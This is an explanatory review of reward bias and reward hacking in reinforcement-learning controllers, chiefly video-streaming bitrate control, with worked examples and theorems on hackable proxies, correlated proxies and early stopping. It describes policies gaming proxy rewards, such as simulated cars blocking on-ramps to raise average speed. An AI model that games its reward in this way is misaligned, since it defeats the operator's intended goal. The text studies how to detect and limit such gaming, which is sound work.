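# Reward bias in learned control policies: how it is detected and what explanation tools have found

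## What reward bias is, and the controllers in which it has been looked for

Reward bias is a systematic preference in which the scoring formula used to train a controller steers it towards behaviour that serves its operator's purpose less well. For example, a video-streaming service can use a neural network to decide how sharp each successive piece of a video should be. Engineers train the network by trial and error. It picks a quality, a formula scores the result, and training makes high-scoring choices more likely. If the formula rewards sharp pictures heavily and penalizes interruptions only lightly, the network can earn a high score while the picture freezes every few seconds. Researchers have looked for reward bias in controllers of communication networks, in robots and in driving systems.

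### Policies, rewards and returns

The controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, the controller observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that determines the action from the observation. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes deterministic policies, which assign one action to each state, from stochastic policies, which assign a probability to each action in a given state. The return is the total reward over time, and the aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

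Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so the quantity to maximise is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37% of its full weight.

Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, used that value for Pensieve, the streaming controller that later researchers have examined most often. The streaming service cuts a video into chunks of about four seconds and stores each at several bitrates (the amount of data per second of video, a rough measure of sharpness). Pensieve picks the bitrate of the next chunk, a task called adaptive bitrate streaming. It observes recent download speeds and times, the sizes of the next chunk, the amount of video in the player's buffer, the number of chunks left and the last bitrate.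 It outputs a probability for each of six bitrates.

During training, a simulator replays recorded network conditions. After each run, the algorithm estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's average behaviour in that state, then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the better actions more probable. The viewer's experience affects training only through the reward, so anything the reward formula omits or underweights has too little influence on the policy.

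The intended goal is what the operator wants from the controller, whether or not it is written down. The proxy reward is the formula used in place of that goal during training.

### The streaming reward

Mao and his co-authors took their formula from earlier work on streaming. For a video of N chunks it reads:

$$\text{QoE} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} q(R_n) \;-\; \mu \sum_{n=1}^{N} T_n \;-\; \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \left| q(R_{n+1}) - q(R_n) \right|$$

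QoE stands for quality of experience. R is the bitrate of a chunk, and q(R) is the quality a viewer supposedly perceives at that bitrate. T is the time in seconds that playback stalls while the chunk downloads, and μ is the penalty per second of stalling. The last sum penalizes every change in quality between neighbouring chunks, up or down, because viewers dislike fluctuating quality.

In the simplest version, q(R) is the bitrate in megabits per second (Mbps) and μ is 4.3. The highest available bitrate was also 4.3 Mbps, so one second of frozen picture cancels the reward for one chunk at top quality. The value of μ is a design choice, and it matters a good deal. On a link that carries a steady 4 Mbps, a controller that always requests the top bitrate needs 4.3 seconds to fetch four seconds of video, so the picture freezes for 0.3 seconds at every chunk. For a 48-chunk video on this link,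 ignoring the wait before playback starts, three possible sessions score as follows.

| Session | Frozen time | Score per chunk at μ = 4.3 | Score per chunk at μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chunk at 4.3 Mbps | 14.1 s, in 47 stalls | 3.04 | 4.15 |
| Every chunk at 2.85 Mbps | none | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 11 chunks at 2.85 Mbps, then 37 at 4.3 | none | 3.94 | 3.94 |

With the low stall penalty, the stuttering session scores higher than every smooth one, since no schedule without stalls can average much more than the 4 Mbps the link carries. A controller trained perfectly on this reward would therefore stutter. With the published penalty, the stuttering session still scores higher than a steady 2.85 Mbps stream, which many viewers would surely prefer, but a smooth schedule that first builds up a buffer scores higher than both.

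The choice of q also affects what the controller learns. Mao and colleagues trained Pensieve with two other versions, one that gives diminishing credit for higher bitrates and one that reserves most of the credit for high definition. Under the high-definition version, the controller learned to fill its buffer at the lowest bitrate, 300 kilobits per second (kbps), and then jump straight to 1,850 kbps. They used several versions because viewers care about different things, so no single formula of this type can be every viewer's intended goal.

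*SABR* (2025), a later streaming framework, still uses the same three terms, with a separate weight on quality changes. In *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) built a controller for Facebook's web video platform. They wrote that the reward weights "cannot be predetermined", because the company wanted to beat its existing algorithm on both quality and stalls. So they searched for weights that did well on those two measurements, retraining the controller for each candidate setting. Far more settings improved quality than reduced stalls. In a week-long trial with more than 30 million sessions, the chosen controller raised the average bitrate by 1.6% and cut stalls by 0.4%. Their procedure adjusts the proxy reward and checks it against separately measured outcomes, so it can only be used where the operator can measure those outcomes.

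### Three other network controllers

Congestion control sets how fast a computer transmits over a shared network. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast fills router queues, delays everyone's packets and eventually loses some. A reward for this task typically adds credit for throughput (data delivered per second) and subtracts for delay and loss, so its designer, like the designer of a streaming reward, must decide how much weight to give each term.

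The other two tasks belong to mobile networks. In the first, an operator may divide its radio capacity into slices, each serving one kind of traffic, and a controller decides how much spectrum each slice receives and how to share it among that slice's users. In the second, a base station with many antennas can serve several phones at once on the same frequencies, but some combinations of phones interfere with one another, so a controller chooses which phones to serve at each moment. *SIA* (Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) studied controllers for both tasks alongside a version of Pensieve. The slicing controller managed three kinds of traffic. The many-antenna scheduler chose among seven users, and its reward gave equal weight to total data sent and to an index of fairness.

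### An unsettled term

Reward bias is a systematic preference, produced by the proxy reward, for behaviour that serves the intended goal less well. "Systematic" excludes the occasional bad decision, and "produced by the proxy reward" is a causal claim that observed behaviour alone may not establish. The literature has no agreed definition of the term. Jabbari and colleagues use "reward bias" and "reward-design biases" to describe faults in a controller's reward, but they don't formally define either phrase.

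Reward misspecification is a related and better-established concept. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes three ways in which a proxy reward can differ from the true reward. In misweighting, the formula has the right terms but the wrong weights, such as a stall penalty of 0.5. In an ontological error, the formula uses the wrong measure for a concept, such as bitrate for perceived sharpness. In an error of scope, it measures the right thing in too narrow a domain, such as counting stalls only on desktop computers. All three are faults in the reward formula, and a faulty formula does not always do harm. Of the nine misspecified rewards that Pan and colleagues built, five lowered the true reward and four did not.

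Reward hacking is the harmful case, where a policy gains proxy reward in a way that makes it worse at the intended goal. Theorists have given exact conditions under which a proxy permits this. Reward bias is a broader and milder concept that covers persistent skews in behavior as well as dramatic exploits.

Specification gaming overlaps with reward hacking, but authors disagree about how much. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) defines it as exploiting the literal reward in a way that diverges from the designer's intent. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which happens during training, from the gaming it studies, which happens in deployment. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first equates the two terms and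 then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour. They separated systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended limits of their environment, but called their categories somewhat overlapping. Counts of "reward hacking" in different papers may therefore not cover the same behaviour.

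Statisticians also use "bias" for an error that does not average out. *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity* (2021) covers a learner that observes the true reward plus noise whose average is nonzero and depends on the state and action. A video player that under-reports long stalls would produce this kind of error. Better measurement removes that error but not reward bias, which occurs when the formula itself rewards the wrong behavior.

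If an engineer adds a constant of one point per chunk to Pensieve's reward, every policy earns 48 more points on a 48-chunk video, and the ranking of policies stays the same. A constant can change the ranking when a policy can lengthen or shorten the task. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, call this effect "reward bias". They studied controllers that learn to imitate an expert and are rewarded for how expert-like each action looks. One common scoring rule never gives negative scores, so extra steps can only add to the return. In their three-state example, the expert walks from the first state to the second and on to the goal. With the reward values they give and γ = 0.99, this direct route earns about 0.77, while a route that turns back once earns about 1.06. A rule that gives only negative scores encourages the controller to end the task early.

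Some additions to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged but still affect which policy training finds. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that bonuses of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s) do not change the optimal policy, where γ is the discount factor, φ is any function that scores states, s is the current state and s′ is the next. Adding a constant b to φ changes each step's bonus by −(1 − γ)b, and the theorem still applies. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested several such shifts on a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and reports that only shifts of zero and one led to policies that solved the task reliably.

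### Four causes of odd behaviour

Partly because of that gap, strange behaviour alone does not show that the reward is at fault. At least four causes can produce such behaviour, and they require different repairs.

The reward may be flawed if the odd behaviour scores higher on it than the desired behaviour does. In the table above, stuttering earns more than a smooth schedule when the stall penalty is 0.5, but less when the penalty is 4.3, so the reward doesn't explain stuttering in the second case. The most direct way to confirm that the reward is the cause is to change it, retrain with everything else fixed, and see whether the behaviour goes away.

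Training may be incomplete, settling on a policy that beats all similar policies but is still far from the best. Dethise, Canini and Kandula (2019), in *Cracking Open the Black Box*, found that the published Pensieve model almost never chose two of its six bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850 kbps. They compared the network speeds in the training and test recordings, found them similar, and left the cause open. They suggested, among other possibilities, that the avoidance was a side effect of the training method, or that skipping those bitrates barely reduces the reward. Jabbari and colleagues later trained a version that also received bandwidth forecasts, and it spent over 58% of its time at 1,200 kbps. The comparison is loose because the recordings differed, but the reward had the same form. This suggests that the reward formula alone does not cause the avoidance.

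A controller's inputs may be missing or misleading. Pensieve's performance fell when Mao and colleagues gave it the download speed of only one past chunk instead of eight. In the forecasting controller of Jabbari and colleagues, two related inputs covered different time spans. The bandwidth input ran from three steps in the past to four in the future, while the throughput input covered seven past steps and the present. The controller's choices depended most on bandwidth values just beyond the present and on a throughput value two steps old, as if it had carried over a position in the list regardless of the time that position represented. After the researchers matched the time spans, leaving the reward formula unchanged, the average bitrate was 9% above that of the controller without forecasts, compared with 1.8% for the misaligned version. The redesign also introduced a different forecasting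 model and more forecasts, so the improvement cannot be attributed to alignment alone.

Training conditions may be unrepresentative. Pensieve used only network recordings with an average speed below 6 Mbps and a minimum above 0.2 Mbps, to exclude cases where the right choice was trivial or no bitrate would work. This filter is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it meant that the controller was never trained on a connection that nearly drops out. The simulator also modelled each download as using the full available speed, which is accurate only with a particular server setting. Such gaps need not ruin performance. A Pensieve model trained only on artificial network data performed within 1.6% to 10.8% of one trained on the real recordings.

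These causes can combine. For example, a reward that penalizes stalls slightly too little may do no visible harm until a missing input makes stalls hard for the controller to predict.

### What an average score conceals

Engineers usually judge a controller by its mean reward. This can hide reward bias, partly because the mean combines terms that the operator may want to keep apart. In video streaming, for example, higher picture quality can offset longer stalls. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022) therefore plots stalling against bitrate minus the penalty for quality changes. The plot shows that one simple buffer-based method accepts lower quality to avoid stalls on stable connections, but repeatedly underestimates the risk of stalls on variable ones. The Pensieve paper also breaks down its scores by term, and shows that its controller did not score best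 on every term even where it had the best total.

A mean also combines results across people and moments, so it can hide rare bad ones. Suppose a congestion controller delivers 99 packets in 20 milliseconds each and the hundredth in a full second. Its mean delay is 29.8 milliseconds, slightly lower than if it had delivered every packet in 30. If it also has higher throughput than a controller that does deliver every packet in 30, it is better on both averages, but someone on a video call will notice the hundredth packet. At Facebook, Mao and colleagues replaced their streaming network with a simple linear formula that engineers could read. In simulation, the mean stall rate worsened by 0.8%, but the 95th percentile, the level that only the worst 5% exceed, worsened by 8.9%. The simplification caused this loss, not the reward, but here too the mean alone would have hidden most of the damage.

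### Why a list of important inputs is not an objective

When a score looks suspicious, users can examine which inputs influence the controller's decisions. Feature attribution methods assign each input a number representing its influence. LIME makes small changes to the inputs around one decision and fits a simple linear model to the controller's responses, using the coefficients as the inputs' weights. SHAP uses a method from game theory to calculate each input's average contribution across the possible combinations of the others. Both were originally tools for explaining classifiers, and both explain one decision at a time, though users can average the results.

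Dethise and colleagues applied LIME to 6,816 Pensieve decisions. The previous bitrate had an average weight of 0.377, the buffer level 0.184 and the latest throughput 0.154, together about 71.5% of the total. They checked the ranking by replacing all the other inputs with their average values, and the controller performed nearly as well. This is good evidence of which inputs the policy uses.

A list of the most important inputs does not reveal the controller's objective, which is a ranking of outcomes. A controller that strongly avoids stalls uses the buffer level to keep the buffer full, but one that tolerates stalls may rely on it just as heavily to judge how far it can drain the buffer for a sharper picture. The buffer would rank near the top for both. Dethise and colleagues also summed the absolute values of the weights, which is a reasonable measure of importance but discards the direction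 of each effect. Even with the signs restored, the weights would show how a choice shifts with the buffer, but not which reward term made that shift worthwhile or whether the operator would accept the tradeoff.

Jabbari and colleagues similarly argue that feature-importance methods would miss a fault at the level of the whole policy. This is plausible given the reasoning above, but they report no trial in which an analyst searched for a faulty reward with LIME or SHAP and failed to find it. They timed the two tools and compared the spread of their scores. An attribution list can still give an analyst good reason to suspect the reward, for instance when it shows that a controller ignores an input the intended goal plainly depends on. To identify the fault in the reward, the analyst then has to connect the controller's actions with their consequences.

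## Theory: when maximising a proxy reward defeats the intended goal

Maximising a proxy reward can help achieve the intended goal for part of training and harm it for the rest. For example, suppose a streaming service has three policies to choose from. Its true reward, the theorists' term for a formula for the intended goal, is picture quality minus 4 times the seconds of stalling. Its engineers underestimated how much viewers dislike stalling, so they trained on a proxy, picture quality minus 1 times the seconds of stalling.

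| Policy | Quality | Stalling (s) | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Moderate | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Aggressive | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

A training algorithm that maximises the proxy score moves down the table from the cautious policy to the moderate one, then to the aggressive one. The first step raises the true score by 0.1, and the second lowers it by 1.1. The moderate policy gains 0.5 units of quality for an extra 0.1 seconds of stalling, or 5 units per second, which exceeds both the proxy's penalty of 1 per second and the true penalty of 4. The aggressive policy gains another 0.5 units for an extra 0.4 seconds, or 1.25 units per second, which is above the proxy's penalty but far below the true one. An engineer who measured both scores after the first step would have seen them rise together and might well have concluded that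 the proxy was sound.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

### Unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of a proxy that can never mislead in this way. Fix an environment and a set of policies. Two reward functions are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ with

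$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable, and a rise in proxy return never lowers the true return, whatever route training takes. Ties are allowed. The moderate and aggressive policies make the streaming proxy hackable, but a better proxy needn't be exact. With only these three policies available, any stall penalty from 2 to 5 avoids ranking a pair the wrong way round.

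That tolerance disappears once the set of policies is large. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues assumes finitely many states and actions, and a policy set that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment of its action probabilities. Call a reward trivial if it gives every policy the same return, and call two rewards equivalent if they rank all the policies identically. The theorem says that if two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on such a set, they are equivalent. The set of all stochastic policies meets the condition, so the only useful unhackable proxy over that set is one that reproduces the true ranking. Rescaling the true reward is therefore safe. So is adding the bonuses of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s) that Ng and colleagues studied, because in a task without a fixed end they shift every policy's return by the same amount.

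The theorem is so restrictive because a policy's return is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of R(s, a)·F(s, a) over all states and actions. Small adjustments to a stochastic policy can shift these visit counts in every direction that the environment allows. Unless the proxy return and the true return increase in exactly the same direction, some shift raises one and lowers the other.

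Randomising between the three streaming policies has this effect. Suppose the stall penalty is 3, which was safe when the service had to pick one policy, but the service can now draw a policy at random before each video. Using the moderate policy for 80% of videos and the aggressive one for 20% gives an average quality of 2.6 and 0.28 seconds of stalling. The proxy score is 1.76, better than the cautious policy's 1.7, but the true score is 1.48, worse than the cautious policy's 1.6. When every mixture is available, any penalty other than 4 gives a proxy that ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true score. Skalse and colleagues use a similar mixing argument for policies that can depend on the past. Policies that depend only on the current state need a longer proof, because mixing action probabilities at every step differs from picking one policy and sticking with it.

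The theorem still applies when the policy set is narrowed to policies within any fixed margin of the best return, or to policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. For finite policy sets, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward has a non-trivial unhackable partner that is not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With two policies, for instance, any two non-trivial rewards rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders.

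A household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean has eight deterministic policies. If each room is worth 1 to the owner, a proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth more to the owner. Leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe here if they are together worth no more than any single room it still rewards.

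Unhackability is too strict to serve as a practical test of a reward. Over all stochastic policies, a stall penalty of 3.9 fails it just as a penalty of 1 does. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict because it counts pairs of policies that training is unlikely to encounter, such as those involving an obscure policy with low proxy reward and high true reward. The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable does not show whether the policy that training produces is beneficial or harmful. To certify a proxy by this standard, an engineer would also need the true ranking of every policy in the set, which would leave little need for a proxy.

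### Proxies that correlate with the goal

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) gives a weaker and more usable definition. It starts from a base policy, whose behaviour the operator already knows, such as the streaming service's existing algorithm. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

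The correlation between the proxy and true rewards can be high under the base policy and break down under optimisation. The two streaming scores differ only by three times the stalling, so they nearly coincide for a player that rarely stalls. A controller trained on the proxy may learn to favour situations where each extra unit of quality adds half a second of stalling, which raises the proxy score by 0.5 but lowers the true score by 1. In a traffic simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded automated cars for average speed, and the cars learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could flow freely. Human drivers, whose behaviour served as the base policy, almost never do this.

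Whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the cautious policy, the aggressive policy is reward hacking and the moderate one is not. If the baseline were instead the service's old algorithm, and that algorithm had a true score of 0.5, neither policy would count as reward hacking, even though the last step of training lowered the true score by 1.1 points.

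Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the base policy in true reward:

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{g - D\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}$$

G is the policy's gain over the base policy in true reward, and g is its gain in proxy reward. Each is a gain in average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The term with D is a deduction for unfamiliar behaviour, and it is zero if the correlation is perfect. D is the square root of χ², a distance between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record the share of time each policy spends on each state and action.

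The distance χ² is the sum of (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀ over all combinations of state and action, where μ is the share of time the new policy spends in each and μ₀ is the base policy's share. Dividing by μ₀ gives more weight to changes in situations that are rare under the base policy. Suppose the buffer is nearly empty in 10% of the base policy's decisions and 20% of the new policy's. With only two categories, "nearly empty" and "not", χ² is about 0.11, and at r = 0.8 the deduction is 0.2 standard deviations. If the share instead rises from 0.1% to 10.1%, the same ten-point increase gives a χ² of about 10 and a deduction of 1.9 standard deviations. The theorem doesn't apply if the new policy visits a situation that the base policy never visits.

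Dividing by r seems to favour poor proxies, but a poor proxy also brings a larger deduction. The most that the bound can guarantee is (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times D. That multiplier is 0.5 at r = 0.8 and only 0.15 at r = 0.3. (The paper's prose describes the bound as decreasing in r, but its formula for this ceiling increases.)

A positive lower bound proves that the new policy is better than the base policy, but training is not guaranteed to find a policy with a positive bound. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed one environment in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero, and another in which maximising the bound yields a policy that is optimal for the true reward.

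The distance has to cover the situations a policy reaches as well as its choices within them. A common alternative, used when training chatbots on human feedback, is to penalise changes in action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty of that type can guarantee against reward hacking in general. In their counterexample, the base policy leaves a certain state with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the new policy doubles that probability. With γ = 0.99, the probability rises only from 1% to 2%, but the share of time spent in that state falls by a third, and the policy spends that time in a state with high proxy reward and low true reward instead. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments with longer tasks, penalising the distance between occupancy measures worked better than penalising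 changes in action probabilities.

To use the bound, an operator needs to know r but not the whole true reward. The operator can estimate r by scoring a sample of the base policy's ordinary decisions on the intended goal. A streaming service, for example, might ask viewers to rate moments from existing sessions. This requires much less information than a full ranking of policies, but the estimate is only as good as the ratings.

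### The geometry of Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true return often rises before it falls, which neither definition does. The paper represents each policy's visit counts as a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Because return is linear in visit counts, a reward function is a direction in this space, and policies further along that direction have higher return.

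Karwowski and colleagues measure the disagreement between a proxy and the true reward as an angle, after projecting both rewards onto the directions in which policies can differ. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank every policy identically.

Training can be pictured as a walk that starts inside the solid and always moves in the direction that raises proxy return fastest. At first the walk runs straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true return if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. When the walk hits a face, it slides along it in whatever permitted direction still gains the most proxy return. This can lower the true return, but only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. The walk may hit many faces in turn. The proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the way,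 so a fall in true return becomes more likely late in training.

Optimising an imperfect proxy only sometimes makes the true return fall. Karwowski and colleagues paired known true rewards with proxies at various angles to them in small artificial environments such as grids, trees and randomly generated tasks. The true return rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. They sampled these rewards at random, so the figure does not estimate how often reward functions designed by engineers fail.

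The geometry also yields a rule for when to stop. Let θ be an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and let η be a policy's vector of visit counts. Training should stop at the first policy π_i for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} \;<\; \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1\rVert.$$

The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of change in behaviour, and MR₁ is the projected proxy reward. Once the gain is below the threshold, at least one reward within θ of the proxy would get worse on the next step. While it is at or above the threshold, none would. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality reversed, but the corollary is right.)

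This example applies the rule to the three streaming policies, with quality and stalling as the two axes. The proxy reward vector is (1, −1) and the true reward vector is (1, −4), so the angle between them is about 31° and the threshold is 0.73. Moving from the cautious policy to the moderate one raises the proxy score by 0.4 over a distance of 0.51, or 0.78 per unit. This is above the threshold, so training continues. Moving from moderate to aggressive raises the proxy score by 0.1 over a distance of 0.64, or 0.16 per unit. This is below the threshold, so training stops at the moderate policy, which has the best true score.

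However, an engineer would have to guess the angle θ, and an underestimate is riskier than an overestimate because it can remove the protection altogether. A guess of 40° raises the threshold to 0.91 and stops training at the cautious policy, which gives up a small real improvement. A guess of 5° lowers the threshold to 0.12 and lets training continue to the aggressive policy.

Even with the right angle, the rule can stop too early. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, it prevented every drop in the true reward but gave up 10% to 44% of that reward on average, depending on the type of environment. It stops as soon as any reward within the angle would fall, even if most of them, perhaps including the true one, would still rise. It also requires visit counts, which are hard to estimate for a large controller. The rule therefore suits cases where a fall in the true reward would be much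 worse than a missed improvement.

### How far later theorems reduce the need for knowledge

Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 change what the operator has to know. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy and train the policy against the worst of them. With g and D as before, their lower bound on the true improvement G is

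$$r\,g \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D^2-g^2}.$$

A little algebra shows that the new bound is never lower than that of Laidlaw and colleagues. With r = 0.8, D = 1/3 and g = 0.3, it guarantees an improvement of about 0.15 instead of 0.125. But both bounds become positive when g exceeds √(1 − r²)·D, so the new one does not guarantee improvement for any additional policies. Both also require the operator to supply r.

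This result is closely related to the geometric account. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and Karwowski and colleagues also derive a training objective for the worst reward within a given angle. Both objectives credit a policy for moving in the proxy's direction and penalise it for moving perpendicular to that direction, at a rate equal to the tangent of the angle. They measure the angle differently, because a correlation gives more weight to situations that the base policy visits often.

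Feedback during training can also provide information about the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses such feedback to correct the proxy. Its main theorem guarantees that the best policy for the repaired proxy earns at least as much true return as the reference policy. The method relies on feedback instead of assuming that the proxy and true rewards are correlated, so the operator needs a source of judgements about the true goal.

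*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an exact answer for one restricted kind of update, in which a controller imitates only past runs that counted as successes. It compares the improvement from using a proxy for success with the improvement from using the real criterion. In each state, the ratio of the two is the product of two factors. One is the correlation between the real and proxy advantages of the available actions, where an action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average. The other measures how strongly the choice of action affects proxy success compared with real success. If the correlation is 0.6 and the other factor is 2, the proxy gives 1.2 times the improvement, so an imperfect proxy can produce more improvement than the real criterion in a single update. A negative correlation makes the update harmful. Computing the ratio also requires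 data on real success.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) makes much weaker assumptions. It considers a family of output distributions in which a single parameter sets how strongly the proxy influences the choice of output. Its theorem places some general conditions on that family, but its only assumption about the true reward is that it is bounded. Under these conditions, as the proxy's influence grows, the expected true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The result doesn't hold for every family. Suppose four outputs have rising proxy scores and true scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1. If probability shifts from each output to the next, the expected true score rises, falls and rises again. A user therefore has to check that the family meets the theorem's conditions. Even if it does, finding any turning point requires measuring the true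 reward.

There may be a limit to how little information about the true reward a proxy can safely carry. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures this information in bits. Unless the number of bits is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy does worse than an uninformed policy. However, a companion result, "Goldilocks' Law", shows that for any positive number of bits, some proxy improves on present performance, provided the agent's capabilities are limited enough. In the streaming example, a training algorithm too weak to find the aggressive policy would likewise have left the service with the moderate one.

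A controller that learns in an inaccurate simulator can perform poorly even with a perfect reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* replaces the two rewards in the definition of hackability with two models of how the environment responds to actions. If policies may depend on the past, any two non-trivial models that rank policies differently will rank some pair in opposite orders. Restricting the controller to a finite set of policies, which guaranteed a way to avoid such reversals for rewards, does not guarantee one for models. But the paper derives a limit on how far ahead the controller can plan, called a horizon, within which a relaxed form of safety holds. For a controller like Pensieve, which learned in a simplified simulator, a drop in real performance could therefore come from the simulator even if the reward formula were exactly right.

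## Theory: how much behaviour reveals about the objective

The theorems so far start from a reward and predict how optimising it will affect the true goal. An auditor often has to reason in the other direction, from a controller's choices to the reward that would explain them, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm takes a record of choices, assumes they are optimal or nearly so, and searches for rewards that would make them so. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell called the main obstacle degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal.

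Inferring the reward weights from a policy's choices is useful even to an auditor who has the reward formula. If the inferred weights differ from those in the formula, the formula alone does not explain the behaviour, and the auditor should look at the training or the inputs.

### What one bitrate choice implies

Suppose a streaming controller has just fetched a piece of video at 1.85 Mbps and must choose a bitrate for the next two pieces. Staying at 1.85 will cause no stall, while moving both pieces up to 2.85 is expected to cause a 0.2-second stall. Under the linear streaming reward, staying scores 1.85 + 1.85 = 3.70. Moving up scores 2.85 + 2.85 − 1.00 − 0.2μ = 4.70 − 0.2μ, where 1.00 is the penalty for the change in quality and μ is the stall weight. If the controller stays because staying scores higher, μ must be above 5.

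At the stall weight of 4.3 that Mao and colleagues used in Pensieve's linear reward, moving up scores 3.84, which is 0.14 points more than staying. A controller that stays may have been responding to signs of a longer stall, since staying is the better choice whenever the expected stall exceeds about 0.23 seconds. Training may also have stopped slightly short of the best policy, or the controller may have been trained with one of the other two reward formulas that Mao and colleagues used for Pensieve.

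| Reward used for Pensieve | Stall weight | Staying | Moving up | Weight above which staying wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in bitrate | 4.3 | 3.70 | 3.84 | 5.0 |
| Logarithmic | 2.66 | 3.64 | 3.54 | 2.2 |
| High-definition | 8 | 24.0 | 25.4 | 15 |

Staying is the right choice under the logarithmic reward because that reward gives less credit for extra bitrate, even though its stall weight is the lowest of the three. An auditor who wrongly assumed the linear reward would conclude that the controller's designers had penalised stalls more heavily than they did for Pensieve.

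The inferred weight also depends on how far ahead the controller plans. Over three pieces, with the same single stall, staying scores 5.55 and moving up scores 7.55 − 0.2μ, so choosing to stay would imply a weight μ above 10.

### Why many rewards fit one policy

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Rescaling a reward does not change which policy is best, so behaviour can reveal the stall weight only relative to the credit for quality. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) add that a constant reward fits any behaviour, so no amount of observation can rule it out.

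Potential-based shaping, the family of bonuses of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), hides more. Along any path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\gamma\varphi(s_1)-\varphi(s_0)\;+\;\gamma^2\varphi(s_2)-\gamma\varphi(s_1)\;+\;\gamma^3\varphi(s_3)-\gamma^2\varphi(s_2)\;+\;\dots$$

Every term except −φ(s₀) cancels with a neighbouring term, and the starting state does not depend on the policy. For example, a streaming engineer could set φ to a tenth of the number of seconds of video in the buffer, and to zero once the video ends. The new formula would appear to reward a full buffer for its own sake, but the optimal policy would not change, so nobody could detect the extra term by watching an optimal controller.

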